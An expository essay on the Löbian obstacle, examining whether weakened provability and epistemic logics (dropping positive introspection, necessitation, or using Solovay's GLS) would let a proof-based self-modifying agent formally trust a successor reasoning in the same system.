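# Whether weakened provability logics let a self-modifying agent trust its successor

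## What an agent must prove before it trusts a successor

The Löbian obstacle is a limit on how far an agent that acts on formal proofs can trust another agent that reasons as it does. A proof-based agent acts only after proving, in some fixed system of axioms and rules, that the action serves its goal. If it can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to continue its work, it needs a proof that the successor will act well too. The obvious argument is that the successor acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, the agent cannot prove the second claim if it and its successor reason in the same ordinary, consistent system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out this consequence for self-modifying AI in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which are agents that build further agents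 like themselves.

A provability logic has a symbol, □, that means "it is provable that". Löb's theorem rests on a few principles about □ and a few ordinary rules of inference, and its proof fails in a system that lacks any of them. Logicians have built several such systems, some for reasons unrelated to agents. What an agent would gain by reasoning in one depends on what it has to prove and on which step of Löb's proof fails in that system.

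### The proof-based agent

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple design of this kind. The agent has a fallback policy that assigns a default action, such as doing nothing, to every observation. An untrusted program, the suggester, proposes an alternative action together with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent takes the suggested action if it verifies the proof, and otherwise takes the default action. The agent therefore does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is, provided that the theorems of the proof system are true. The design closely follows Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier proposal for a program that rewrites itself once it finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

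The mathematician Nik Weaver uses a more general vocabulary in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He gives each action a licence, which is a condition that the agent must prove before it may take that action. For an agent with a goal G, the licence for an action a is the sentence "if the agent takes a, then G".

Fallenstein and Soares concede that nobody expects a real agent to handle the physical world by formal proof alone, but they defend the model because source code is a mathematical object. A system that needs very high confidence in some property of its next version's code will probably use formal logic. Most automated gates on self-modification today are reward models, test suites or automated reviewers, the kind that Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) analyse in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, but some check proofs. In *A Rational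 Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) presents a programming-language interpreter that programs can modify while it runs, provided each modification comes with a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts. The proof must show that the change only extends the language and does not alter existing behaviour. One accepted change lets a number act as a function, so that the expression (2 3 4), previously meaningless, evaluates to 24. The gate rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

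Such a gate checks one proposed change against one stated policy. The harder case is a successor that will find its own proofs and act on them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the obstacle as a barrier to fully certifying such a successor, and accepts approximate trust over a bounded period instead.

### Why one trusted sentence is not enough

We need to distinguish two ways of saying that a system T proves φ. The statement T ⊢ φ, made from outside T, means that φ has a finite proof from T's axioms. The sentence □φ expresses the same claim inside T. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that proofs can be coded as whole numbers, so "some number codes a proof of φ" becomes a sentence of arithmetic that T itself can use in its proofs. The standard example of such a system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

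Weaver begins with a limited form of delegation. An agent builds an assistant that only searches for proofs, in the same system T that the agent uses. Suppose the assistant reports that it has proved A, a sentence that would license an action the agent wants to take. The agent can infer □A from the report, but it cannot infer A, because that would require □A → A, which T does not prove in general. The agent can still establish A by fetching the assistant's proof and checking it line by line. This is tedious, and the agent already knows the proof will pass, but it works because the agent has one known sentence and one finished proof.

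The agent has no such workaround when its successor acts for itself. Suppose the successor, like the agent, reasons in T and takes an action only when it has proved the licence for it. Write a for "the successor takes action a". To approve the successor, the agent has to reason roughly as follows.

1. If the agent builds the successor, the successor will take some action a.
2. The successor takes a only after proving its licence, so □(a → G).
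3. □(a → G) → (a → G).
4. Hence a → G, and since the successor does take a, G.

Line 1 is an assumption about the environment, and the agent can establish line 2 by reading the successor's code. The argument depends mainly on line 3, which belongs to the reflection schema, the collection of all sentences of the form □φ → φ. The agent needs such a sentence for every action the successor might take, since it does not know which one the successor will choose. People who design capable agents are usually in the same position. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers decided to run it against Garry Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They relied on a general argument that its search through the game tree aimed at winning. A proof-based agent also needs a general argument, which the schema supplies.

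The agent cannot replace the schema by proving a → G for each action beforehand, because it would have to do all of the successor's thinking and would fail for harmful actions, where a → G is false. It also cannot prove that the successor will never prove a → G for a harmful action. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so proving that T fails to prove even one sentence amounts to proving that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

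An AI Alignment Forum post, *a simple model of the loebstacle*, gives an example in which a sequence of agents all search for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA). Each agent can continue, quit or "explode", and continuing is best as long as no later agent explodes. If PA were inconsistent, the next agent's first proof search would succeed whatever it was looking for, and with some search orders that would make it explode. PA cannot rule this out, so the agent finds no proof that continuing is safe. It does find a proof that quitting is good enough, so it quits, although its successor would not in fact have exploded. With a more favourable search order the same agents continue for ever, but the post describes this success as too fragile to build on.

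### Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem needs three principles about the provability predicate of a system T such as PA. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, explains why each holds.

- Necessitation: whenever T ⊢ A, also T ⊢ □A. A proof of A has a code number, and T can verify by plain computation that this number codes a proof of A.
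- Distribution: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, one gets a proof of B by joining the two and writing B as the last line.
- Positive introspection: T ⊢ □A → □□A. Here T has to reproduce, within its own axioms, the argument for necessitation. The details take about a dozen pages.

The proof also needs a fixed-point sentence. For any property of sentences that T can express, Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that T proves equivalent to the claim that S itself has the property. For Löb's theorem the property is "if this sentence is provable, then A", which makes S equivalent to □S → A. (The same construction with "true" in place of "provable" gives Curry's paradox, a seeming proof of any A whatever.)

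Löb's theorem is that if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A. To prove this, assume that T proves □A → A. Each line below is a theorem of T, with what it relies on in brackets.

1. S ↔ (□S → A) (fixed-point sentence)
2. S → (□S → A) (one direction of line 1)
3. □(S → (□S → A)) (necessitation, from line 2)
4. □S → □(□S → A) (distribution and modus ponens, from line 3)
5. □S → (□□S → □A) (distribution, from line 4)
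6. □S → □□S (positive introspection)
7. □S → (□S → □A) (chaining lines 5 and 6)
8. □S → □A (contraction, from line 7)
9. □S → A (line 8 and the assumption □A → A)
10. S (modus ponens, from line 9 and the other direction of line 1)
11. □S (necessitation, from line 10)
12. A (modus ponens, from lines 9 and 11)

Contraction is the easiest of these resources to overlook. Line 7 uses the assumption □S twice, once to get □(□S → A) and once, by positive introspection, to get □□S. Line 8 merges the two uses into one. Ordinary logic allows this automatically, so the textbook proof goes from line 5 to line 8 without mentioning it. The philosopher Graham Priest makes it a separate step in an essay for Inference (2021), because the proof fails at that step in a logic where each use of an assumption counts separately.

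None of the twelve lines uses excluded middle, the principle that every sentence or its negation holds, so a logic that gives up only this principle is still subject to Löb's theorem. Weaver's proposal gives up excluded middle but also replaces formal provability with assertibility.

If T proves a sentence A, it also trivially proves the schema's instance □A → A, because anything implies a theorem. By Löb's theorem, these trivial instances are the only ones T can prove. When A is 0 = 1, □A → A is the statement that T proves no contradiction. So if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As Priest points out in Inference, if the axioms of T are sound, then anything T proves is true, so every instance of the schema is true, including those T cannot prove. People who trust T therefore have good reason to believe every instance, but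 an agent confined to T can prove only the trivial ones.

Making the schema an axiom does not help. One can construct a system T that contains the schema for its own provability predicate, but T is then inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show the consequence for their agent, which needs the schema for sentences of the form "this action is at least as good as the fallback", where the fallback is to do nothing. With the schema as an axiom, the agent can prove by Löb's theorem that every action, however disastrous, is at least as good as doing nothing.

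Löb's theorem can also work in an agent's favour. FairBot is a program for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual cooperation. It reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate. Let φ be the sentence "both cooperate" for two FairBots that face each other. If a proof of φ exists, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. Levine notes that PA can verify this, so PA proves □φ → φ and, by Löb's theorem, φ. The implication holds here because the programs' search for a proof makes φ true. An agent that assumes the schema for every sentence can also prove a → G when a is harmful, even though nothing makes a → G true in that case.

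### How trust runs out along a chain

An ordinary system can prove the reflection schema for a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection schema for provability in Tₙ. Every system in this series is consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of large infinite number whose existence is a somewhat stronger assumption than ZFC. An agent that reasons in T₇ can carry out the four-line argument for a successor in T₆, since line 3 is now an axiom. That successor can approve an agent in T₅, and so on down to T₀. Fallenstein and Soares observe that this allows seven rewrites. The agent in T₀ cannot justify another in this way.

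Each successor can also prove strictly fewer theorems than the agent that built it. T₇, for example, proves that T₆ is consistent, and T₆ does not. The successor may search faster or run on better hardware, but it cannot prove some licences that its parent could. One can start higher by extending the series of theories through the infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so any line of agents that steps down at each generation eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed endless chains by less ordinary means, which have drawbacks of their own.

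The problem arises even when an agent leaves its code unchanged. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, that decision also determines which program will act at the next moment, so the agent has to justify it like any other. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as an "AI suicide problem", in which most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would choose to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. Agents that trust only successors built differently from themselves avoid this, but they have to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code.

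Researchers therefore want a solution to provide stability under self-examination. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski defines this without reference to proofs: a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. Membership of T₇ does not tile, because the agent has to leave T₇ to approve of its successor.

### An axiom schema and a rule that resembles it

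The schema is easy to confuse with a weaker rule for passing from provability to truth, which allows one to infer φ whenever T ⊢ □φ. With the schema, an agent can suppose that its successor has proved φ and conclude φ under that assumption. The rule can't be used this way, because it applies only once □φ is itself a theorem.

The rule is harmless for PA, as an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows. If PA is sound and proves □φ, then □φ is true, which means PA already proves φ. The rule therefore adds no new theorems, but it could still save a lot of work. Weaver imagines an agent that has a short proof that A is provable, where the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

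A companion exercise shows where the rule and the schema differ. Suppose that T is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence, and that it obeys the rule. If T proves □φ, the rule gives φ, and □φ → φ follows. If T refutes □φ, then □φ → φ holds because its first half is false. Either way, T has the schema. The rule and the schema can therefore differ only where T leaves □φ undecided. An agent considering a successor is in this position. It has proved that □(a → G) will hold for whatever action a the successor takes, but it has not proved □(a → G) for any particular a, so it cannot apply the rule.

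According to *Vingean Reflection*, a system with an inference rule from □φ to φ would be inconsistent. This seems to contradict the exercise, but both claims are correct because □ means different things in them. In the exercise, □ means provability in PA, and the rule is an observation about PA from outside. In the paper's claim, the rule is part of a system T*, and □ means provability in T*, with that rule included. A contradiction then follows in three steps.

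1. T* proves □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), because anyone who has a T*-proof of □(0 = 1) can add one more line to it by the rule.
2. That sentence has the form □φ → φ, with □(0 = 1) for φ. By Löb's theorem T* proves □(0 = 1).
3. The rule then gives 0 = 1.

So an ordinary consistent system can obey the rule as a matter of fact, but it cannot list the rule among its own.

Another response changes the condition for acting instead of the logic. Weaver considers an agent that accepts □A as permission for anything that A permits, without concluding A. This handles the assistant's report and the astronomically long proof. It does not handle an agent that has proved "A or □A", because the agent may be unable to prove either half, even though either would be enough to permit the action. It also does not extend to a successor. According to Weaver, an agent using an assistant has to endorse one judgement that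 an action is permitted, whereas an agent delegating action must "globally affirm" every such judgement that the second agent might make.

### Four tests for a weakened logic

A logic can avoid Löb's theorem without helping the agent, so every approach in the following sections is judged by the same four tests.

Acceptance requires a theory to prove every instance of the reflection schema, □φ → φ. PA proves □(2 + 2 = 4) → 2 + 2 = 4 because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. But if PA is consistent, it does not prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so it fails the test. Löb's theorem bears directly on this test, which is also the one a weakened logic is most likely to pass.

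A logic passes the test of use if an agent that has the schema can act on a sentence it knows to be provable, either because it can derive the sentence or because knowing that it is provable is enough. *Vingean Reflection* gives the example of an agent that runs short of memory, writes its results in a notebook, and finds φ there a week later. An ordinary agent can infer that it must once have proved φ, and hence that □φ, but it can go no further and has to prove φ again. Accepting the schema does not guarantee that the agent can use it. In a logic without modus ponens, an agent might have both □φ and □φ → φ as theorems and no way to derive φ from them.

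To pass the inheritance test, an agent must be able to approve a successor with the same axioms and rules as itself. The agent in T₇ fails because it can approve only an agent in T₆. A logic might also fail less obviously, if the successor kept every axiom but had to follow stricter or looser rules than its parent.

Reliability requires that the sentences licensing actions be true, not just provable, and that the agent reach its goal. The other three tests cannot establish reliability, because an inconsistent system passes all of them. It proves every sentence, so it accepts the schema, can act on anything in its notebook, and approves successors of its own strength without limit, along with any other successor.

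The procrastination paradox illustrates a less obvious failure of reliability. As Fallenstein and Soares describe it, an agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next moment with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later. Since it trusts that proof, it concludes that waiting is safe, and it waits. Every later self does the same, so the button never gets pressed. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC has no general reason to trust the later proof, so it cannot show that waiting is safe, and it presses the button.

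## Dropping positive introspection, and why it is not enough

The proof of Löb's theorem uses positive introspection, □φ → □□φ, only once, and an agent could apparently drop it while keeping ordinary logic and necessitation. Seth Ahrenbach proposes this in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), though for agents that have knowledge and beliefs instead of formal proofs.

### Two logics of knowledge and belief

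Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists often describe rational agents with modal logics in which Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and Bφ that it believes φ. In S4, whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it, which is called positive introspection. S5 adds negative introspection: if the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not. KD45, a common logic of belief, has both kinds of introspection but requires beliefs only to be consistent with one another, not true. All three logics include distribution and necessitation.

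Ahrenbach argues that these logics "crash" if the agent can form the self-referential sentences used in Löb's theorem. S4 and S5 contain Kφ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem they prove every φ. KD45 lacks this schema, but it requires beliefs to be consistent, which gives it the one instance B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

Denying the agent such sentences would be one way out, but Ahrenbach replies that this would make the logics unsuitable for human-like agents, and that many of them already contain self-reference. For instance, a sentence is common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. Ahrenbach instead removes positive introspection, and keeps the principle that knowledge is true on the grounds that dropping it would go against the whole history of Western philosophy.

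Ahrenbach calls a logic "Löb-safe" if each of its operators either lacks something that the proof of Löb's theorem needs or does not guarantee consistency. The stronger of the two proposed logics has modus ponens, necessitation for K, and the following axioms.

- Distribution, for K and for B.
- Truth: Kφ → φ.
- Belief Consistency: Bφ → ¬B¬φ.
- Knowledge entails Belief: Kφ → Bφ.
- Reasonable Belief: Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ.

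Under Reasonable Belief, an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The weaker logic replaces this axiom with Supported Belief, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ, which requires only that an agent that believes φ not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach considers and rejects a stronger axiom, Bφ → BKφ, which would commit the agent to believing that each of its beliefs is knowledge. Since knowledge entails belief, that axiom would also bring back positive introspection, Bφ → BBφ.

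Ahrenbach uses a small model to show that Löb's theorem, which for belief takes the form B(Bp → p) → Bp, fails for B. Models of these logics consist of possible worlds, some of them accessible from others, and Bφ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. Suppose a model has two worlds, w and v, where v is the only world accessible from either, and p is false at v. Then Bp is also false at v, so Bp → p is true there. At w, therefore, B(Bp → p) is true but Bp is false, which makes B(Bp → p) → Bp false.

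### Montague's theorem

Both logics still become inconsistent when we add the sentences that Ahrenbach wants the agent to have. The logician Richard Montague published the argument for this in 1963. It uses a fixed-point sentence φ that amounts to "the agent does not know this sentence".

1. φ ↔ ¬Kφ (fixed-point sentence)
2. Kφ → φ (truth)
3. Kφ → ¬Kφ (lines 1 and 2)
4. ¬Kφ (line 3, since Kφ would imply its own negation)
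5. φ (lines 1 and 4)
6. Kφ (necessitation, from line 5)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, and the argument uses neither positive introspection nor distribution. Ahrenbach, who does not cite Montague, cannot exclude φ while admitting the sentences used to prove Löb's theorem. Those sentences have the form S ↔ (KS → A) for any sentence A, and when A is 0 = 1, the right-hand side is equivalent to ¬KS. Removing positive introspection therefore cannot make S4 or S5 consistent here, because truth and necessitation are enough to produce the contradiction.

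A slightly earlier result, by David Kaplan and Montague in 1960, does not need the full rule of necessitation. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, gives both theorems in modern form. The 1960 version assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, that the agent knows this, and that it knows whatever follows in PA from something it knows. Let κ be a sentence equivalent to K¬κ. PA proves that K¬κ → ¬κ implies ¬κ. The agent knows K¬κ → ¬κ, so it also knows ¬κ. This makes κ true, but ¬κ is also true because the agent knows it.

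Philosophers call this family of arguments the knower paradox. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, regards it as one of the toughest paradoxes because it assumes only that knowledge is true and that one can come to know a sentence by deducing it from known premises. Schwarz thinks the easiest response is to deny the second assumption, so that somehow nobody can come to know φ by following its proof. A proof-based agent can hardly accept this, since following proofs is its only way of learning anything.

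The problem also arises for predicates other than "knows". A commenter on Schwarz's post replaces "knows" with "is ignorant of the fact that", which also applies only to truths. Lines 1 to 5 then prove a sentence and prove that a given person is not ignorant of it, even if, as the commenter suggests, that person is a baby.

### Models without self-reference

Ahrenbach also proves that the two logics are sound and complete for a class of possible-worlds models. Each axiom corresponds to a condition on accessibility between worlds. For example, Truth requires every world to be accessible from itself, and Belief Consistency requires at least one world to be accessible from each world. The proof uses a theorem of Henrik Sahlqvist that covers all axioms of a certain syntactic form, which the axioms of both logics have. The proof is correct for the language of the two logics, but that language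 has no equivalent of Gödel's diagonal lemma, so a model need not contain any sentence p for which p ↔ ¬Kp is true at every world.

This kind of soundness guarantees little, as the simplest model shows. The model has a single world, accessible from itself for both knowledge and belief, so Kφ and Bφ have the same truth value as φ. All of Ahrenbach's axioms are true in it, but so are all the axioms of S4, S5 and KD45, the logics that are supposed to crash. In this model p ↔ ¬Kp reduces to p ↔ ¬p, which no truth value satisfies.

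A larger model does not help, as long as every world is accessible from itself. Suppose p ↔ ¬Kp is true at all worlds. If p is false at some world, then Kp is true there, so p is also true there by the truth axiom, which is a contradiction. Hence p is true at every world, but then Kp is also true at every world, which makes p false. *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) derives a similar contradiction without the rule of necessitation, from the truth axiom and the assumption that the equivalence holds at all accessible worlds. Giving up the rule and choosing a different accessibility relation does not repair the logics either. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) points out that necessitation holds in every model of this type, so an agent without it needs a different semantics.

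Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch, in *Possible-Worlds Semantics for Modal Notions Conceived as Predicates*, studied models that must interpret self-referential sentences. In these models □ is a predicate that applies to names of sentences, as provability is in arithmetic. According to the lecture slides *Possible Worlds*, a pattern of accessible worlds supports such a model for every assignment of truth values to the basic sentences if and only if it contains no endless path. A path that keeps returning to the same world counts as endless. The proof that patterns with endless paths fail uses Löb's theorem.

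Ahrenbach's model against Löb's theorem contains such a path, because v is accessible from itself. Bq is true at v exactly when q is, so q ↔ ¬Bq cannot be true there. Löb's theorem does fail for an agent with self-referential beliefs, but this model does not show it, and a different argument is needed.

### Belief on its own

Montague's argument does not apply to B, which has no truth axiom. To examine belief separately, we have to remove K from the logic, which also removes Reasonable Belief and Supported Belief. This leaves distribution, Belief Consistency and necessitation, which we now have to assume for B directly. Dropping positive introspection does work for this reduced logic.

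The argument uses a sentence λ that is equivalent to ¬Bλ, the statement that the agent does not believe λ. If the agent believes λ, it also believes ¬Bλ, by distribution. With positive introspection it would believe Bλ too, so Belief Consistency would rule out Bλ. That would prove λ, and necessitation would then give Bλ, a contradiction. Without positive introspection, the argument stops after showing that an agent that believes λ also believes ¬Bλ.

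We can use a chain of worlds from the slides to show that no other argument leads to a contradiction. Number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on. No world is accessible from world 0, and from each later world only the one just before it is accessible. At world 0 the agent believes every sentence, because there is no accessible world to make one false, and we can then work out its beliefs at each later world in turn. The sentence λ is false at even-numbered worlds and true at odd-numbered ones. Belief Consistency is true everywhere except at world 0. If a sentence is true at every world from world n on, the agent believes it at every world from world n + 1 on. A theorem whose proof applies necessitation k times is therefore true at every world after world k. Since 0 = 1 is not true at any world, it has no proof.

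The Friedman–Sheard theory of truth, introduced in 1987, is consistent for much the same reason. Its truth predicate T has all the properties we required of B. Under T, it is also the case that a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not, and "every number has property P" is true exactly when each instance is. As Gorbow explains, Volker Halbach proved that every finite part of the theory has a model in the ordinary whole numbers. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so any theorem purely about numbers is true.

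The theory as a whole, however, is ω-inconsistent. It proves that some number has a certain property, but also proves, for each individual number, that it lacks the property. A theory of belief has the same defect if the agent believes that every number has P whenever it believes each of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. Ahrenbach's logics avoid this problem because they have no quantifiers, but an agent that plans over an unlimited future would have to deal with it.

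The agent can now prove B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, whereas PA cannot prove the corresponding statement about its own provability predicate. The agent can therefore rule out that its successor believes a contradiction. However, it cannot infer a → G from the successor's belief that action a would achieve the goal G, since consistent beliefs may still be wrong about a.

Adding the missing schema, Bφ → φ, would bring back Montague's contradiction with B in place of K. The weaker assumption that the agent believes every instance of the schema also leads to a contradiction. Suppose the agent believes Bλ → λ. By necessitation it also believes λ → ¬Bλ. Together these imply ¬Bλ and hence λ, so it believes both. Since Bλ is therefore a theorem, necessitation gives BBλ, and the agent believes both Bλ and ¬Bλ. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) likewise concludes from Kaplan and Montague's version that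 "mere *belief* in soundness is already deadly".

### From proofs to knowledge

Suppose an agent had a consistent theory in which knowledge is true. To approve a successor, it would have to show that the successor acts only on knowledge. But the agent can see from the successor's code only that the successor acts on sentences the successor has proved. The agent therefore needs a further principle, □φ → Kφ, where □ stands for provability in the successor's system. Combined with Kφ → φ, this gives the reflection schema, □φ → φ. If the successor reasons in the same system as the agent, Löb's theorem applies again. Weakening K does not prevent this, because PA proves positive introspection for □.

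Gorbow's own system, KT, replaces the schema Kφ → φ with a single axiom stating that every sentence the agent knows is true, where "true" is the Friedman–Sheard predicate T. KT keeps necessitation and is consistent. Montague's argument fails because Kφ now implies only T(φ), and KT does not prove T(φ) → φ when φ is Montague's sentence. KT must also omit positive introspection, since Gorbow proves that adding Kφ → KKφ for every φ makes it inconsistent. One can consistently add a restricted form, under which an agent that knows that φ is true also knows that it knows φ.

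For sentences that mention neither knowledge nor truth, KT proves that T(φ) and φ are equivalent. If an action a and a goal G can both be described without mentioning either, the agent can infer a → G from the successor's knowledge that a → G, whereas it could not infer this from □(a → G).

KT also has an axiom stating that agents know everything provable in DCB, a part of KT that includes arithmetic and basic principles of belief but not the axioms for truth. Gorbow notes that DCB cannot be replaced with KT in this axiom, because KT would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. An agent reasoning in KT can therefore trust a successor reasoning in DCB, but not one reasoning in KT. The successor is again weaker than its parent, as in the series of theories that descends from T₇. Replacing knowledge with belief does not remove the restriction,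 because □φ → Bφ and Belief Consistency would also let the system prove its own consistency.

One might instead define belief to include everything the successor can prove. Schwarz considers the set of sentences deducible in PA from an agent's beliefs. If a program can list those beliefs, this set automatically satisfies all three principles used in the proof of Löb's theorem, including positive introspection. So a designer cannot simply leave positive introspection out of a successor whose beliefs are the output of a program.

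Samuel Alexander proved related results about machines whose knowledge a program can list. Here K is an operator, which cannot form self-referential sentences by itself. But a machine that knows its own code can form them in ordinary arithmetic, such as a sentence equivalent to "program e never lists this sentence", where e is the number of the machine's own program. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2011) shows that a machine that knows only truths can know that it does, or can know its own code, but not both. The proof does not assume positive introspection, so dropping positive introspection does not remove the conflict. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) constructs a machine that has positive introspection, knows its exact code and knows only truths, but does not know that it knows only truths.

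With several machines, the restriction depends on how they are ordered. Alexander shows that if the order has no infinite descending sequence, each machine can know the exact code of all the others and know that those below it are truthful. If there is such a sequence, and the machines know some basic facts about computable ordinals, this knowledge is impossible.

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) applies the idea to machines that build other machines. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a more formal version of the argument, using programs as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything names 0, a program that prints only that program names 1, and in general a program names the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal named by the programs it prints. A machine's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than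 every ordinal for which it knows a name.

Suppose a machine X builds Y and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. X can write a program that prints every name Y would ever list. Because X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that this program is itself a name for an ordinal. That ordinal is Y's rank, so X's rank is higher. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the machines in an endless line cannot all know this much about their successors, even if each successor is faster than its parent. The argument also covers a machine that rewrites itself. Endless descending chains of theories do exist, but Alexander holds that they can be built only in languages too weak to express the facts about ordinals that the argument needs.

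Alexander does find a gap. Two machines that trust each other could each write part of a successor and keep that part secret. Neither would know the successor's full code, so neither could write the program that lists its names, and the successor's rank could be higher than theirs. But if a single earlier machine had built both of them and could work out the successor's code and truthfulness from theirs, the successor's rank would still be lower than that machine's.

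## Dropping necessitation

In Montague's argument, the contradiction appears only when the agent applies necessitation to a sentence derived from the schema □φ → φ. An agent without necessitation can keep the schema, along with classical logic, distribution and positive introspection. Robert Solovay described such a logic in 1976. Unlike Ahrenbach's logics, it has an exact interpretation in arithmetic, where self-referential sentences are unavoidable.

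### Solovay's two theorems

The logic extends GL (for Gödel and Löb), the standard logic of provability in PA. Formulas of GL are built from variables for sentences, the usual connectives, □, and ⊥, which stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. GL's axioms are the tautologies, distribution, and □(□A → A) → □A, which expresses Löb's theorem inside the system. Its rules are modus ponens and necessitation. Positive introspection needs no separate axiom because it follows from the others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* shows.

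To get an arithmetical reading of a formula, one replaces each variable with a sentence of arithmetic and reads □ as "PA proves that". Solovay showed in *Provability interpretations of modal logic* (1976) that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves all its arithmetical readings.

Solovay's second theorem concerns truth instead of provability. GL does not contain the schema □A → A, although every reading of it is true. Adding all its instances to the theorems of GL, with modus ponens as the only rule, gives a stronger logic. *The Logic of Provability* (Japaridze and de Jongh 1998) calls this logic S. Other authors call it GLS, which avoids confusion with the fixed-point sentence S in the proof of Löb's theorem. The theorem states that GLS proves a formula exactly when all of its readings are true of the ordinary whole numbers.

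One half of this theorem, that every reading of a theorem of GLS is true, is easy to prove. PA proves only truths, so every reading of □A → A is true. Every reading of a theorem of GL is also true, because it is a theorem of PA. Modus ponens preserves truth, so GLS cannot prove ⊥, which is false, and is therefore consistent. The argument covers self-referential sentences, because a variable can stand for any sentence of arithmetic.

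The other half requires a false reading for every formula A that GLS does not prove. For any such A, there is a finite possible-worlds model with a starting world 0 at which A is false, and at which □B → B is true for every part □B of A. Solovay's construction defines a computable path through the model that starts at world 0 and moves to an accessible world w only when a search finds a PA-proof that the path does not end at w. Each variable p then stands for the sentence "the path ends at a world where p is true". If the path left world 0, it would end at some world w even though PA had proved that it does not end at w. PA proves no falsehoods, so the path stays at world 0, and the resulting reading of A is false.

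An agent that knows GLS therefore knows every general principle about provability in PA that the language of GL can express. It can also recognise these principles by computation, because GLS proves A exactly when GL can derive A from the sentences □B → B for the parts □B of A, and an algorithm can decide what GL proves. This completeness does not extend to formulas with quantifiers. Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no list of axioms captures the quantified principles of provability that PA can prove.

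### What the agent proves about PA

The twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem fails in GLS at line 11. Lines 1 to 8 are theorems of PA, so necessitation is valid there. Line 9 uses □A → A, which is now an axiom, and line 10 derives the sentence S from it. Line 11 would use necessitation to derive □S, which means that PA alone proves S. The agent has no reason to believe this, since its proof of S used an axiom that PA lacks.

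The simplest example takes ⊥ for A. Each line below is a theorem of GLS.

1. □⊥ → ⊥ (an instance of the schema)
2. ¬□⊥ (line 1, rewritten)
3. □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥ (an axiom of GL)
4. □¬□⊥ → □⊥ (line 3, rewritten)
5. ¬□¬□⊥ (lines 2 and 4)

Line 2 means that PA is consistent, and line 5 means that PA does not prove its own consistency. Onoprienko and Vereshchagin (2026), in *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions*, use the same sentence, □⊥ → ⊥, to show that GLS lacks necessitation, since GLS proves it but does not prove □(□⊥ → ⊥). By line 5, GLS refutes □(□⊥ → ⊥), so restoring necessitation would make GLS inconsistent.

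GL also proves that ¬□⊥ is equivalent to ¬□¬□⊥, so the sentence expressing PA's consistency is equivalent to its own unprovability. Montague's argument uses a sentence of this kind. The first five lines of that argument can be derived in GLS, and all of them are true.

If the agent read □ as "I can prove that", line 5 would mean that it cannot prove the sentence on line 2, which it has just proved. The logic is consistent because □ describes what a reasoner confined to PA can prove. The agent has proved that such a reasoner cannot prove PA's consistency, although the agent itself can.

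### A successor with the same axioms

Let PA₁ be PA together with every sentence □φ → φ, where □ still means provability in PA. An agent that reasons in PA₁ passes the test of acceptance for PA. Like the agent in T₇, it can approve a successor that reasons in the system one step below its own, here PA.

The agent also passes the reliability test, because all the axioms of PA₁ are true and so every licence the agent proves is true. If each agent in a line trusts only weaker systems, the line is finite and its last agent presses the button, so the procrastination paradox does not arise.

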